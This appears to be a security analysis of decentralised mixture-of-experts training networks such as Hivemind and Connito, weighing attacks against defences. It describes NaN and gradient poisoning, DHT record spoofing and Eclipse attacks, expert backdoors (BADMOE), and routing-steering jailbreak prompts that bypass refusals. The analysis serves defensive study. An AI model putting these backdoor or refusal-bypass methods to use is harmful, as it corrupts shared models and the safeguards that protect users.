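Ryabinin and Gusev had much larger networks in mind, but size gives limited protection. With 10,000 equal hosts, four experts per token and 32 layers, each token makes 128 calls and has a 1.3% chance of reaching a particular host. A 500-token text has a 99.8% chance of reaching that host at least once. Their claim holds better for the experts in their own language-model test, which contain attention, because the router there chooses hosts once per sequence. The same host would then receive only about 1.3% of the texts.

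The layer multiplies each expert's answer by that expert's share, which limits the harm from a wrong vector of normal length. But the protocol doesn't limit the length. If a token's vector has length 1 and the expert's share is 0.73, an answer of length 100 adds a vector of length 73. After normalisation, the original vector makes up about 1% of the result. A trainer could cap the length of each answer, but the cap would have to differ between experts, because some models depend on a few "super experts" that legitimately produce enormous values.

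The most destructive answer is NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined number. Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. Attention uses softmax, which divides by a sum, so one NaN vector makes the result NaN for every later token in the text. The prediction error and the gradients calculated from it are then NaN too. The trainer sends those gradients to the experts that the text used, and each host immediately applies them, which turns the expert's weights into NaNs. A text of 500 tokens uses practically all 64 experts in every layer. Without a check, one bad answer to one honest trainer could turn the weights of all 2,048 experts into NaNs, and those experts would then return NaNs to everyone else.

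Trainers can catch undefined numbers (NaNs) by turning on an optional check in Hivemind. Hivemind lists no such setting for expert servers, so a hostile trainer can send NaN gradients straight to a host.

A host can also do damage during the backward pass by returning a false gradient, even one whose values are all finite. The trainer's shared layers and the experts in the layers below, which sit on other people's machines, then learn in the wrong direction.

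During training, the router gives some protection against bad hosts. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *When MoE Meets Blockchain*, put ten experts on ten machines, three of them malicious, and had the router pick three experts per input. The router gradually chose the bad experts much less often, because using them increased the error. Accuracy still suffered, and the other experts did nearly all the work. In another test, they trained the model in a safe environment and then moved it to a network with malicious machines. The router was no longer learning, so it kept sending inputs to the bad experts, and accuracy fell sharply. If the router used all ten experts equally, 71% of inputs would reach at least one of the three bad ones. A malicious host can therefore avoid the router's protection by behaving well until training ends.

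### Backward requests as write access

Since each backward request updates an expert's weights, every trainer can change experts that it doesn't host. The host can't tell whether the gradients it receives come from a real prediction error. A hostile trainer can therefore invent inputs and gradients that teach an expert to respond to chosen inputs in a chosen way. Honest trainers' updates counteract this, but mainly on inputs similar to their own.

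Hivemind's default optimiser, Adam, limits how far a single request can move the weights at once, but it also prolongs the damage. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It then moves the weight by:

η × m / √v

Here η is the learning rate. With the usual settings, each update adds 10% of the new gradient to m and 0.1% of its square to v. Suppose a weight's gradient is normally about 1 in size, and a hostile request supplies 1,000. Then m jumps to about 100 and v to about 1,000, so the weight moves by 3.2η, and by about 32η in total before m fades. But v fades much more slowly, and it shrinks every honest correction while it is high. After about 5,800 more updates, honest corrections are still only half their normal size.

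A host can guard against huge gradients by capping the gradient's length, which Hivemind supports but leaves off by default. But a server combines requests that arrive together into one batch, so if one trainer sends a huge gradient, scaling the total down to the cap shrinks the other trainers' gradients to almost nothing. The cap also limits only the size of each step, while an attacker can send many requests under many names. It doesn't remove NaNs either, since a gradient that contains one has an undefined length.

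### Why experts can't check one another

Ryabinin and Gusev suggest that a trainer with answers from several experts could use statistics to resist sabotage, for example by ignoring outlying gradients, though they say such techniques need careful design. The best-known rules of this kind come from training in which many workers send updates for the same weights. Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours, and another rule takes the median of each coordinate. Both rely on honest workers sending similar updates, but two experts in the same layer compute different functions.

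Suppose a token uses three experts. Two honest hosts return (4, 0) and (0, 3), and a third returns (1, 1) without computing anything. The coordinate-wise median of the three is (1, 1), the false answer. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes the same difficulty among cooperating language-model agents that exchange internal vectors. An honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not, so the paper treats the usual aggregation rules only as a starting point for experiments.

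These rules suit the shared layers better, because in SPES and FoMoE every node trains its own version of the shared weights. One hostile node can shift a plain average by any amount, but a median would limit its effect.

There are fewer versions of each expert to compare. SPES takes each expert from the one node that trained it, so a corrupted expert reaches every node at the next exchange. Early in training, SPES then blends similar experts, which mixes part of the corrupted expert into others. In FoMoE, an overlap of 2 produces two versions of each expert. Comparing them can reveal a disagreement but not which site caused it, and taking a median requires at least three versions.

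### Hidden behaviour and steered routing

A backdoor is harder to notice than a fault that makes a model answer everything badly, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, put backdoors into three open mixture-of-experts models: Mixtral 8×7B, OLMoE and a 16-billion-weight DeepSeek model. They changed experts that the target task seldom uses, which barely affected ordinary answers, and used triggers that make the model's unmodified router select those experts.

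The tests covered five tasks, including classifying the sentiment of a text and refusing particular requests. For most combinations of model and task, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen output more than 98% of the time. With seven general-purpose defences, the rate stayed above 80%. Removing the seldom-used experts disabled the backdoor but made the model much worse at unrelated tasks.

These success rates don't carry over directly to an expert host, because Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads a complete public model, alters it and publishes it again. Their method also adjusts the attention layers, so a host that can change only its own experts would presumably do worse. Their analysis shows that, for a given token and routing choice, altering an expert changes the layer's output by at most the expert's share times the change in the expert's own output. A hostile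 host therefore needs the router to choose its expert at the right moment and give it a large share.

Open networks make some things easier for such an attacker. The owner of a Hivemind server can choose exactly which experts to host, and a trainer can change experts on other machines by sending backward requests. If few honest trainers use an expert, few updates will undo the change.

An attacker can also manipulate routing through the input alone. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that steer a model's routing so that it answers harmful requests it would normally refuse. The prompts were developed on open models and tested on six commercial services from five developers (OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral). Existing prompt-based attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on average, and adding the routing method to one of them raised this to 39.7%. Fei and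 colleagues tested two defences, strengthening the weaker experts and favouring the experts most associated with refusals, but neither stopped the attack.

A trainer in an expert-sharded network doesn't need such prompts because it runs the router itself and can block some experts and call others. Fei and colleagues cite several earlier attacks that work this way. Those attacks didn't extend to commercial services because the attacker has to control the model. A trainer that changes its own router affects only its own outputs and those it serves to others. But a network that lets strangers run routers can't rely on the model's training to make it refuse harmful requests.

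| Attack | What the attacker has to control | What the attack can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs or gradients | One expert host | Texts that reach the host, and other peers' weights through the backward pass |
| Hostile backward requests | One trainer | Any expert the trainer can contact |
| The backdoor of Wang and colleagues | A complete copy of the model, including attention, but with the router unchanged | Answers to inputs that contain the trigger, for everyone who uses the altered copy |
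| Blocking or favouring experts | The router, while the model is running | Outputs that pass through that router |
| The prompts of Fei and colleagues | Inputs only | The answers to those prompts |
| False DHT records | One or more DHT nodes | Trainers that look up the affected experts |

### The DHT as part of the router

The router's weights score positions on a grid, but the trainer uses the DHT to look up which positions hold an expert and which machine serves it. A peer that can falsify these records can redirect tokens without changing any weights.

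When two records for the same key conflict, a node in Hivemind's DHT keeps the one that expires later. Experts' records expire after five minutes by default, and hosts keep renewing them. If a hostile peer announced someone else's expert at its own address with an expiry date a year away, nodes following these rules would reject the real host's announcements for the whole year. The documentation lists no upper limit on expiry times.

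A peer can also announce experts that don't exist, since Learning@home leaves part of the grid empty for newcomers. Suppose a 1000 × 1000 grid has 10,000 real experts and one peer claims the other 990,000 positions. If the router scores real and false positions about equally, about 99% of the trainers' choices would go to that peer, which wouldn't need to hold any weights. It could return false vectors or not answer. Hivemind lets trainers set time limits for replies but sets none by default.

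Ryabinin and Gusev also mention Eclipse attacks, in which hostile peers surround a victim until it communicates only with them. A node's identifier determines which records it keeps. Hivemind chooses identifiers at random by default, but an owner can set one by hand. Five nodes keep each record by default, so an attacker who registers five identifiers closer to a key than any honest node's controls every copy of that record. For the key 1011 in the earlier four-bit example, the closest possible identifier is 1011 itself. Fewer than five may be enough, because a lookup normally accepts the first unexpired record it finds.

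If an attacker controls every peer a trainer contacts, every expert the trainer finds belongs to the attacker, who then affects all of the trainer's inputs instead of a small fraction. Kademlia, on which Hivemind's DHT is based, gives established nodes some protection because a node with a full contact list replaces an old contact only if that contact has stopped responding. A new node starts with an empty list, so it depends on the honesty of the first peers it contacts.

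Hivemind has tools against some of these attacks. An operator can add validators that sign and check records, and an authoriser that does the same for requests. The default configuration has neither. A signature proves which key wrote a record, but the network still needs rules for who may hold a key and which experts that key may announce. Nodes also ignore unresponsive peers, for five seconds at first and doubling after each further failure, but this doesn't affect a peer that responds promptly with false records.

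The documentation also warns that a call to a remote expert can freeze indefinitely if the trainer sends inputs of the wrong shape. The warning is about programming mistakes, but the trainer gets the expected shapes from the host, so a hostile host could presumably cause the same freeze by giving false ones.

### Checking copies of the same expert

A network can check an expert's answer by having another machine run the same expert on the same input. Zhu and colleagues propose a system, B-MoE, that does this. It keeps the experts in shared storage and the router on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. Every machine downloads all the experts the router chose, runs them and posts the results, and the blockchain's nodes accept the most common answer for each expert.

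Zhu and colleagues tested B-MoE under attack on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. They report that it improved test accuracy by at least 45% in training and 44% in inference over an ordinary distributed mixture. The vote fails if more than half of the machines are malicious. It also takes ten times the computation, because ten machines each do the same work. Every participant can copy the experts it downloads, so the weights are no longer secret.

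Fewer copies cost less but leave gaps. Suppose a tenth of the hosts cooperate in an attack, the network places copies at random, and trainers accept the majority answer. With three copies, the attackers hold at least two of them with a probability of:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The table applies this calculation to the example model, in which each token uses 64 experts, and to a pipeline with 32 stages:

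| Copies of each part | Experts whose vote the attackers control | Tokens that use at least one of them | Chance that the attackers control at least one pipeline stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 of 2,048 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 3 | 57 | 84% | 60% |
| 5 | 18 | 42% | 24% |

In a pipeline, every token passes through every stage, so attackers who control one stage can change every token's vector as they like. With five copies of each stage, though, they probably control no stage. In the expert-sharded network they almost certainly control some experts, but each expert contributes only its share to the tokens that use it. Capping the length of the vector each peer returns would therefore help more with experts than with stages.

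Pipelines are also easier to check in practice. Checking a token takes one comparison per stage, for a total of 32, compared with 64 for the experts. Networks such as Agora already run several machines in each stage to share the work. Hivemind's DHT seems to list only one address per expert, so a trainer would have no second copy to compare against.

Copies also have to match, which is difficult during training. In Agora's run, for example, machines hosting the same stage had somewhat different weights. A checker therefore has to accept small differences, and a careful saboteur can make changes small enough to pass.

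Connito avoids this by checking finished updates instead of individual answers, because it argues that a network can't grow if its checkers have to repeat the work. It trains groups of experts on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays its participants. Participants called miners train the experts, and others called validators score the results. According to Connito's *Under the Hood of Evaluation*, a validator loads a miner's experts into a copy of the full model and measures the model's prediction error on up to 50 batches of text, chosen using a seed that miners can't guess. Several miners can train the same group, so Connito expects good updates to replace bad ones.

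Other rules give miners fewer ways to interfere. According to Connito's *Model Distribution*, the server checks each miner's signature and gives miners only the group of experts assigned to them. Connito's *TEFT* describes training that changes only the chosen experts. The router also stays frozen, according to TAO Daily's *Connito just released their whitepaper. Here’s what’s interesting about the subnet*. The project's owner sets up Connito's DHT, which carries messages between validators, so miners don't depend on a public DHT to find experts.

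A test of average error can expose useless updates but miss a backdoor. Wang and colleagues' altered models still performed normally on ordinary inputs, which is what such a test measures. Connito considers it practically impossible to fake progress without real training, but a miner could do the real training and also add a backdoor.

Connito's method also needs validators who hold the whole model and a miner who submits finished weights. In a Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts layer, no finished weights are submitted, because the experts stay on their hosts and change with every backward request. A trainer can still run a rougher test by leaving out one host's answers for a few batches and seeing whether the error falls. This would expose a host that returns rubbish, but not one that returns false answers only on rare inputs or only to other trainers.
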